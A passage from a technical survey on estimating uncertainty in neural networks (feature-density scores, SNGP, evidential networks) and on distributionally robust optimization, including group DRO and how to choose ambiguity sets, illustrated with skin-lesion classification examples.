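One simple method fits a Gaussian to the features of each class after training. If class c has mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new feature vector z from that class is

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

This distance accounts for how much the class normally varies. Suppose moles have variance 4 along one feature and 0.25 along another. A lesion 2 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 if it differs along the first feature and 16 if it differs along the second. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used the distance to the classes as an uncertainty score, with one covariance matrix for all classes.

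*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) combines the Gaussians into a mixture density, q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where π_c is the share of class c in the training data. A low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty. The method (DDU) measures aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the ordinary softmax output, which is meaningful only for familiar inputs.

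Feature density and softmax entropy cannot replace each other. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have familiar features, so its density can be high even though its label is unclear. Softmax entropy fails on unfamiliar inputs because a single network can give a confident prediction where the members of an ensemble would disagree.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the separation with active learning, using a pool that held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting digits by feature density led to 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Accuracy never got above about 50% with softmax entropy, because that method kept selecting ambiguous digits.

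### Gaussian-process layers

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced, replaces the final layer itself. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated, and here it depends on the distance between their features:

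k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2).

Suppose the function's value is known exactly at one training example and its prior variance is 1. At distance d from that example, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. As d grows, the mean logit approaches 0, so in a two-class problem the predicted probability approaches 50%.

Fitting an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples. SNGP approximates it by applying a fixed set of random cosine functions to the features, followed by a linear layer, and uses a Laplace approximation for the posterior over that layer's weights. SNGP resembles the last-layer Laplace method, but cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the logits can't grow without limit as they do in a ReLU network.

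### Feature collapse

All these scores depend on the network's features. Like a last-layer Laplace posterior, they cannot distinguish an unfamiliar lesion from a common mole if the network gives both the same features. Researchers call this feature collapse.

Ordinary training encourages feature collapse because a classifier needs only the information that separates its classes. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse with neural collapse, in which the features of all the training images in a class shrink towards a single point. A developer may not notice feature collapse, because networks with and without it can have the same test accuracy, as they did in a toy problem in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022).

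The usual remedy limits how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. SNGP relies on residual blocks, which compute h(x) = x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times the change in x, with α below 1, the triangle inequality gives L₁ = 1 − α and L₂ = 1 + α. Spectral normalization enforces this limit on g by capping how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

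The guarantee weakens with depth. With α = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to 0.1% of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. Liu and colleagues accept that preserving distances exactly is impossible when there are fewer features than pixels. They also consider it undesirable, because a very strict limit would let the network do little more than copy its input.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

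| Uncertainty score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU density | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Entropy of a five-network ensemble | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

One network with a density score performed about as well as five networks. On ImageNet-O, a harder set of unfamiliar objects, DDU scored 59% with a ResNet-50, compared with 55% for disagreement in a three-network ensemble. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections or spectral normalization, DDU scored 52% and the ensemble 57%. All four scores are close to guessing. DDU's weaker result with VGG-16 fits the feature-collapse explanation, although the two architectures also differ in other ways.

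Researchers dispute how much the constraint itself helps. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) confirms that two-sided constraints reduce collapse but attributes most of the reduction to the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its inputs did not prevent collapse. Keeping more information can also do harm. A digit classifier forced to encode colour performed worse on coloured digits. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, go further, saying that such constraints don't effectively improve detection or calibration, though they advocate a rival approach.

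*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that small Lipschitz constants (the L₁ and L₂ above) make collapse worse, because a function that changes slowly pulls its outputs together. This argument applies only to the upper bound. The method in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024), which sets both bounds directly, shrank the region of high confidence around the training data.

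### Embeddings from vision-language models

Recent work applies the same scores to models that already have rich features. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images, turns images and text into vectors called embeddings. It classifies a photograph by finding the text with the closest embedding, such as "a photo of a husky". In the following experiments, AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score ranks CLIP's wrong answers above its right ones.

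*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) leaves CLIP unchanged, compresses its image embeddings to 128 dimensions and fits a Gaussian to each ImageNet class. The confidence score is the average of the predicted class's softmax probability and its normalized Gaussian density.

| Test images | Softmax alone | With class Gaussians |
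|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 88.0% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 81.3% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet-A (naturally difficult) | 76.1% | 68.8% |

The Gaussians describe what each class looked like in the training images. They helped on similar new photographs, but on ImageNet-A, where the shift is much larger, they made the score worse than it was with softmax alone.

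*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updates the Gaussians during use. Its method passes an image's density and the entropy of its class probabilities under the mixture to a small network trained to predict CLIP's errors. The method's AUROC was 92.4% on ImageNet, 90.5% on ImageNet-R (which includes cartoons and other unusual styles) and 86.3% on ImageNet-C. ViLU, an earlier error predictor that stays fixed after training, scored 89.5%, 78.2% and 73.4% on the same three datasets.

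Some of that advantage comes from access to unlabelled test images. When Zhou and colleagues combined ViLU with a separate method for adapting to test data, it scored 84.1% on ImageNet-R and 80.5% on ImageNet-C, closing about half the gap. Updating also carries a risk that these tests of error prediction don't measure. If a clinic suddenly receives many photographs of eczema, the Gaussians may move towards them until eczema no longer looks unfamiliar.

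### Networks that output a distribution over predictions

A network can also output its epistemic uncertainty directly, as a probability distribution over its possible predictions. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_k for each of the K labels:

Dir(p | α) ∝ Π_k p_k^(α_k − 1).

With α₀ = Σ_k α_k, the mean prediction for label k is m_k = α_k/α₀ and its variance is m_k(1 − m_k)/(α₀ + 1). The ratios of the parameters determine the prediction, and their sum determines how firmly the network holds it. The entropy decomposition also has a closed form. The aleatoric part, in nats, is

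E H[p] = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ_k m_k ψ(α_k + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. The epistemic part is the entropy of the mean prediction minus this amount. The table gives the results in bits for three labels: melanoma, mole and eczema.

| Parameters | Mean prediction | Standard deviation, melanoma | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
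| (1, 1, 1) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.24 | 1.585 | 1.202 | 0.383 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.08 | 1.585 | 1.538 | 0.047 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.04 | 0.420 | 0.379 | 0.041 |

A Bayesian who starts from (1, 1, 1), where every prediction is equally plausible, adds 1 to a label's parameter each time that label occurs. The parameters (10, 10, 10) therefore correspond to nine cases of each condition, which is good evidence that such lesions are ambiguous. The parameters (28, 1, 1) correspond to 27 melanomas and no cases of the other two conditions.

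Sensoy and colleagues' evidential deep learning (2018) builds on this idea of counting. As *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) explains, it replaces the network's softmax layer with one that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each label, and sets α_k = e_k + 1. Each label gets a belief of e_k/α₀, and the remainder, K/α₀, is the uncertainty, which is 1 for the first row of the table and 0.1 for the other two. Malinin and Gales (2018) train prior networks to output a concentrated Dirichlet for familiar examples and a flat one for deliberately unfamiliar examples. Manchingal and colleagues object that suitable unfamiliar examples may not be available.

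### Whether labels can teach a network its own ignorance

An evidential network learns to output its "counts" by minimizing a loss on labels, whereas a Bayesian's counts come from data. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that such losses give no incentive to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Proper scoring rules work for ordinary probabilities because the labels follow a true distribution, but the network's epistemic uncertainty has no true distribution, and no training example is labelled with one.

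The simplest loss draws a prediction p from the network's distribution Q, scores it against the label y, and averages. With a Brier score and two labels (y is 1 for malignant and 0 for benign), this equals

E_Q[(y − p)²] = (y − m)² + Var_Q(p),

where m is the mean of Q. Any spread in Q only adds to the loss. If three of five similar lesions are malignant, the best Q puts all its weight on exactly 60%, as it would after 3,000 of 5,000. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens with any convex loss, including the logarithmic one.

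Many evidential methods therefore add a penalty, λ KL(Q ‖ uniform), to the loss on each example, which rewards a spread-out Q. With logarithmic loss, one can calculate the result for a group of identical lesions of which a fraction f are malignant. The best Q is a two-label Dirichlet with parameters

(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ).

The parameters do not depend on the number of lesions in the training data. With f = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, they are (7, 5), the same as for the Bayesian posterior after six malignant and four benign lesions. The network would output the same uncertainty after training on a million lesions. In effect, the developer chooses the amount of evidence, 1/λ, before seeing any data.

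Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that a large λ prevents Q from converging on the truth, and that a very small one removes the uncertainty from the start. They leave open whether some intermediate values avoid both problems. Their simulation is weaker evidence than the theorems, because it shows that λ sets the scale of the uncertainty but not that the uncertainty fails to shrink. With λ = 1, the entropy of Q fell from 9.6 bits after 10 examples to 3.2 bits after 100,000. It was also 6.53 bits both for λ = 0.1 with 100 examples and for λ = 10 with 10,000. These values are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, as a prior is in Bayesian inference.

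One reply is to make λ smaller as the dataset grows. In the calculation above, λ = 1/N gives the exact posterior for N identical lesions. Bengs and colleagues object that the developer would still be controlling the uncertainty by choosing λ. A real dataset also has thousands of examples of some lesions and two or three of others, so no single λ is right for all of them. Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, address this by tying each input's counts to the density of its features, so they depend on features that haven't collapsed.

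Later analyses support the criticism. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) find that the epistemic uncertainty of evidential methods does not vanish even with infinite data. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) report problems with identifiability and convergence, and describe the resulting uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman also co-wrote the second paper, but Shen's group is separate.

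The best argument for evidential networks is that their uncertainty scores can be useful even on an arbitrary scale, because detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking them above familiar ones. Shen and colleagues agree that evidential methods can work well on such tasks, but say they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. The loss does not ensure this ranking by itself, because it applies only at the training inputs. Far from those inputs, a ReLU network's evidence can grow along a ray just as its logits do. Shen and colleagues found that adding uncertainty about the model itself made the estimates more faithful and improved results on practical tasks. However, this requires extra computation, which single-network methods were meant to avoid.

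## Optimizing for the worst case in a set of data distributions

Bayesian averages, ensembles and single-network methods mainly help a user see when a prediction may be wrong. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead trains the model so that its errors stay small if the data change. It picks the parameters with the smallest worst-case expected loss over an ambiguity set 𝒬 of data distributions. In the formulas below, sup (supremum) denotes this worst case, the highest expected loss that distributions in 𝒬 reach or approach.

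Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. A related method from the 1970s, robust optimization, guards against the worst single outcome in a set and ignores probabilities. DRO is less extreme because it averages over outcomes and takes the worst case only over distributions.

Suppose a lesion classifier has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of cases and 1.0 on the remaining 10%, the hard cases. Its average loss is 0.19. If any case might be up to five times as common at a new hospital, hard cases could make up 50% of patients there, and the expected loss would be 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the new hospital might see only hard cases, the worst expected loss is 1.0. The classifier is the same in all three calculations, so the losses differ only because of the developer's choice of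 𝒬.

### Fixing the mean and variance

Scarf's ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Such moment sets require little data, but they include implausible distributions. Suppose lesion depth is standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the loss is 1 for a depth of 3 or more and 0 otherwise. If depths are Gaussian, the expected loss is about 0.001. A distribution with 10% of lesions at 3 and 90% at −1/3 has the same mean and variance, but its expected loss is 0.1.

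A few thousand measured depths would rule out that second distribution, but it would stay in the set because the set depends only on the two moments. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this weakness led researchers to build ambiguity sets as neighbourhoods of a reference distribution P, usually the training data, with a radius that can shrink as more data are collected.

### Reweighting the training data

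An f-divergence ball limits how much more or less common each kind of case may become. It contains every Q with

D_f(Q ‖ P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)] ≤ ρ,

where dQ/dP is the ratio of new to old probability and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the KL divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The fivefold limit in the example corresponds to an f that is 0 for ratios up to 5 and infinite above that.

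Checking every Q in the ball is impossible, but for the KL divergence the worst case has a dual formula with a single unknown, λ:

sup over Q of E_Q[loss] = min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E_P[exp(loss/λ)].

To prove this, let P_λ be the distribution that reweights each case in proportion to exp(loss/λ). Expanding the divergence between Q and P_λ gives

KL(Q ‖ P_λ) = KL(Q ‖ P) − E_Q[loss]/λ + log E_P[exp(loss/λ)].

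The left side is never negative and KL(Q ‖ P) is at most ρ, so E_Q[loss] cannot exceed the dual expression for any λ. The two are equal when Q is P_λ and λ is chosen so that KL(P_λ ‖ P) = ρ. The worst-case distribution therefore up-weights cases exponentially in their loss.

In the lesion example, a KL radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.33. A radius of 0.51, where λ is about 0.41, gives 0.55, the same as under the fivefold limit. The worst-case loss reaches 1.0 at a radius of log 10, or about 2.3.

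No distribution Q in a KL ball around P, whatever the radius, can include a type of input that is absent from P, because dQ/dP would be infinite there. If P is the training set, every Q in the ball is a reweighting of the training examples. The ball can therefore cover label shift and other changes in the mix of patients. It can also cover some concept shift, by favouring one label among similar lesions that have both labels in the training data. It can't cover images from a new camera or of a condition that the old hospital never photographed.

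*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) argues that allowing the whole joint distribution of inputs and labels to change may be too conservative. It contrasts this approach with marginal DRO, which changes only p(x) and keeps p(y | x) fixed, so it covers only covariate shift.

### Moving the examples

A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions that include new inputs. If two distributions are piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. A ball of radius ε around a distribution contains every distribution reachable by moving its probability an average distance of at most ε.

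If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, these moves can add at most Lε:

sup over Q of E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + Lε.

The bound is exact in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), where the cost is a linear function of the electricity price and L is the plant's net exposure to the market. For example, if a plant must buy 10 megawatt-hours, a radius of €2 per megawatt-hour adds €20 to its worst expected cost. The extra term discourages large exposures, as regularization discourages large weights. Kuhn and colleagues report that many popular regularizers have a robustness interpretation, which may help explain why they work.

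For other losses, the dual formula is

min over λ ≥ 0 of λε + E_P[sup over z′ of (loss(z′) − λ c(z, z′))],

where z is a training example, z′ is an altered version of it and c is the cost of the alteration. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study this formula as a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to mislead it. Their cost is infinite for any change of label, so probability can't pass from malignant to benign, and the ball can't express label shift. They therefore also analyse sets that first reweight the examples and then move them. Earlier experiments had found that the reweighting further improved adversarial training.

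How useful a Wasserstein ball is depends on the distance used to define it. Pixel distance works poorly here, as it does for uncertainty scores. A small ball around the old photographs may exclude those from a new camera, and a ball large enough to include them will also contain many images that no clinic would produce.

### Protecting predefined groups

Developers who suspect a particular shortcut can describe the shift directly. In the earlier ink example, they would sort the training photographs into four groups: melanomas with ink, melanomas without ink, moles with ink and moles without ink. The ambiguity set then contains every mixture of the group distributions, Σ_g q_g P_g, where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group:

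sup over Q of E_Q[loss] = max over g of E_{P_g}[loss].

This set allows extreme changes in the proportions of the groups, as in a hospital where only moles have ink, but no change within a group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) proves that, for groups of equal size, the worst-group problem is also a special case of optimizing over a transport-based set that constrains only the distances between points.

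Group DRO predates neural-network applications, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave it a training algorithm that works at their scale:

1. Give every group an equal weight q_g.
2. Pick a group at random and draw one of its training examples.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
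4. Take an ordinary training step on the example, scaled by q_g.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For example, suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the algorithm updates both weights at every step with η = 0.1. The weight of the harder group grows by about 9% relative to the other at each update. If the losses stayed the same, the harder group would have 90% of the total weight after 25 updates. But training lowers its loss, which slows this growth. The algorithm's training time is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

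### Networks that fit the training data perfectly

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets with misleading shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the model must recognize hair colour in celebrity photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them.

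In the first experiments, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. The loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO's worst-group objective had almost nothing left to reduce. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group of test images, although average accuracy was about 95%. On MultiNLI they scored 65.7% and 66.4%, respectively. But group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%.

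A much stronger penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, prevented the perfect fit. The networks then had to trade some groups off against others, and the choice of objective mattered. After Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed up-weighting of small groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
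| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was between 11 and 41 points higher than that of ordinary training, and its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. Regularization alone doesn't explain the gain. With a strong weight penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 21.3% on the worst group, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. Small groups overfit more, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

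Fixed up-weighting came close to DRO on the two image datasets. For convex losses, some choice of fixed weights always gives the same solution as DRO. Neural network losses are not convex, so this guarantee does not cover them. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a non-convex example in which every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, while DRO achieves 0.6.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that reweighting doesn't affect the final solution when a linear model with more parameters than training examples fits its data perfectly under a squared loss. Every training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, as in the earlier linear model of an ensemble, and reweighting the examples doesn't change this. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination makes the model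 fit all the labels. Ordinary training and group DRO therefore end at the same solution if they start from the same point and both reach zero loss.

Zhai and colleagues extended the proof to very wide networks, assuming that the example weights settle at positive values. They also showed that regularization helps only if it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues observed.

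### Smaller gains in later comparisons

Part of group DRO's reported advantage came from weak baselines. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method on each dataset and selected the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. With this tuning, ordinary training scored 79.7% on the worst group of CelebA, up from 47.8% in the earlier study, and group DRO scored 86.9%. On Waterbirds the two methods differed by only 1.6 points.

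Idrissi and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.8% for this subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO, and subsampling was seven times faster than group DRO. The gap was much larger on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0% and every other method scored below 70%. They suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI affects only a small share of examples.

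Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 for ordinary training. A clinic may therefore gain more from labelling the groups in a small validation set than from labelling the whole training set.

The results are weaker still on shifts that arise in practice. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of such shifts, compared ordinary training with group DRO and two other robust methods. Overall, none of the three improved on ordinary training, and some made performance significantly worse. On a dataset of online comments, ordinary training was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate on the worst group. The robust methods helped there but did not close the gap. For data in tables, *Benchmarking Distribution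 Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) concludes that better accuracy on the original distribution is likely to improve accuracy under shift, and suggests combining group DRO with better architectures.

Results also depend on how the developer defines the groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some groupings made group DRO fairer than the baseline, while others lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. A poor grouping can put cases the model gets wrong in the same group as many it gets right, so the group's average loss looks acceptable.

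*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to training language models in mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning. In a small test, a model with standard training solved 33.9% of problems in the worst group on the first attempt. A simple version of group DRO raised this to 37.7%, but concentrated its weight on about 12 groups. A version that corrects for noisy estimates spread its weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%.

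### When the worst case returns the same classifier

DRO over an f-divergence ball can leave a classifier unchanged even when the model doesn't fit the data perfectly. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proved this first for the error rate, which counts 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one.

Under the fivefold limit, a classifier with a 10% error rate on the training distribution has a worst-case error rate of 50%, and one with a 12% error rate has a worst case of 60%, because the worst-case distribution puts more weight on the cases the classifier gets wrong. It makes no difference whether the errors are spread across all patients or fall on one small group. The classifier with the lower ordinary error rate therefore also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless both worst cases reach 100%.

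Training uses smoother losses, such as the negative log-likelihood, but Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with these. If the class of models is unlimited and the training distribution is known perfectly, DRO with common classification losses has a solution that picks the same labels as the best ordinary classifier. For a real model with limited data, they showed that a DRO solution also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, which could include mislabelled photographs.

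These theorems concern the labels a classifier picks, and DRO can still change its probabilities. Suppose that all the lesions at a clinic look the same, that 4% are malignant, and that any case may become up to twice as common. With the negative log-likelihood, the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss is an 8% chance of malignancy. Benign is the more probable label at both 4% and 8%, but the doctor in the earlier biopsy example orders a biopsy above about 5%, so DRO would change the decision.

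Hu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the freedom of the ambiguity set, in which the weight of each case can change independently. Their remedy is to give all the cases in a group the same weight, so that only the frequencies of groups can shift. With a chi-squared ball of small enough radius ρ, the objective becomes

average loss + √ρ × standard deviation of the group losses.

If the two groups are the easy and hard lesions from the first example, the standard deviation is 0.27. A radius of 0.5 then gives 0.19 + 0.71 × 0.27 = 0.38. The second term is small only if the model does about equally well on every group. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping by label, by subtype, or by when and where the data were collected.

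The experiments measured the worst-case error of linear classifiers, which is their highest error rate under changes in label frequencies within a KL ball of radius 0.5.

| Dataset | Error | Ordinary training | DRO on single cases | DRO on groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | Ordinary | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% |
| | Worst-case | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Satellite images | Ordinary | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
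| | Worst-case | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

On the census data, DRO on single cases changed almost nothing, while DRO on groups greatly reduced the worst-case error. On the satellite images, DRO on groups raised the ordinary error by 7 points without reducing the worst-case error.

### Choosing the radius

The radius can shrink as the training sample grows if it allows only for chance differences between the sample and the distribution it came from, but it should not shrink if it also allows for differences between hospitals.

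To account for sampling error, statistical theory gives a radius at which a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that with N examples in d dimensions, this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), and that no analysis can improve the rate. Halving the radius takes 4 times as many examples in 2 dimensions, about 1,000 times as many in 10, and about 10³⁰ times as many in 100.

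*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls this kind of radius safe but potentially pessimistic, because it ignores the shape of the dataset, and recommends resampling, cross-validation or a learned radius instead. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds that the formula may depend on unknown constants, and proposes conformal prediction as a guide to a sensible scale.

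A radius for real shift is harder to justify. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) writes the cost of a radius r as the sum of two terms:

L × (distance from the ball to the new distribution) + regularization penalty.

Increasing r raises the second term but lowers the first, because the ball extends closer to the new distribution. Choosing the best r requires some knowledge of the new distribution, and the paper concludes that the training data alone give no principled way to set it. Cross-validation on photographs from one hospital doesn't help, because it tests each radius on data that haven't shifted. Records of past shifts are more informative, and the study of virtual power plants suggests testing candidate radii on historical data.

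If the radius is too large, DRO protects against events that will almost certainly never happen. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) describes this problem in power system planning, where conventional ambiguity sets can lead to excessive investment when the model includes rare extreme events.

### Excluding implausible distributions

Much recent work changes the shape of the ambiguity set instead of its radius. The simplest approach is to specify what can change. The 2022 work on parametric robustness sets lets a developer shift, for example, patients' ages and the rules for ordering a laboratory test, while everything else stays fixed. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) similarly builds its set from the covariate and concept shifts expected in a task. Dellaporta and colleagues derive their ambiguity set from a posterior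 over the parameters.

Known structure can also rule out distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) consider several independent quantities that share one unknown distribution. Their example has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, with a reference value of 0 and a loss of (x₁ − x₂)²/2. If the distribution may have an average squared distance of up to ρ from the reference, the worst expected loss is ρ. The usual Wasserstein ball for the pair also includes distributions that violate independence, such as those in which x₂ is always −x₁, and this raises the worst expected loss to 2ρ. Imposing independence makes the set non-convex and the problem much harder, so they solve a series of simpler problems whose answers approach the exact one under suitable conditions.

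An ordinary Wasserstein ball also sets a single limit on the movement of probability, so in the worst case all the movement can happen where the loss is most sensitive. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the space into regions and gives each region its own limit. Suppose the loss rises by at most 1 per unit of movement from one region and by at most 10 from another. A shared limit of 0.2 can add 2.0 to the expected loss, whereas separate limits of 0.1 can add at most 1.1. Separate limits suit sampling error, which tends to be spread fairly evenly when there are many samples. They suit real shift less well if it all happens in one region. Papagoudis and Boskos have so far tested their method only in simulations.

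Held-out data can show where an ambiguity set should extend further. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) starts from a model that predicts a distribution of outcomes, such as the number of power outages after a storm, and checks where held-out outcomes fall within its predictions. If 20% of outcomes exceed the model's 90th percentile, its upper tail is too short, so the method moves its 80th percentile up to the value of its 90th. It applies the same correction to every distribution in the ambiguity set. The corrected set needs a smaller radius to contain the true distribution, and in the outage study it led to better decisions than standard Wasserstein DRO, including for severe events. But the method assumes that the held-out data come from the distribution the model will face, so it corrects for a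 misspecified model but doesn't protect against a later shift.

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) learns a radius that varies with conditions. The target for the radius is a high quantile of the forecast errors under similar conditions. One penalty stops the radius from growing needlessly, and another stops it from collapsing to zero.

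Generative models can include new inputs while keeping them realistic. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, search for the worst case among the distributions that a diffusion model can produce while still fitting the training data well. This limits KL(P ‖ Q), whereas the usual KL ball limits KL(Q ‖ P). If Q consists of 90% old cases and 10% of a type that P lacks, KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite, but KL(P ‖ Q) is only −log 0.9, or about 0.11. This value doesn't depend on what the new cases look like, so the limit alone would also admit absurd images, and only the structure of the diffusion model keeps the new cases plausible.

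In renewable energy forecasting, the average squared error on shifted test sets was 0.016 with the diffusion-based set, 0.029 with a KL ball, 0.034 with a Wasserstein ball and 0.045 with ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) extends the method to other generative models and to image classification.

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) presents a method that needs only samples from the original predictive model, so it also works with proprietary models whose internals are hidden. The method restricts the worst case to a chosen family of generators and measures its distance from the original samples with a smoothed Wasserstein distance. If the loss is Lipschitz, the radius, which is the largest distance allowed, also bounds how much the expected loss can change. Compared with decisions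 that trust the original model, the method reduced the excess cost of inventory decisions in rare conditions by 60% and collisions in a navigation task by 50%. These comparisons test the method against having no protection, which is a weaker test than comparing it with other ambiguity sets.

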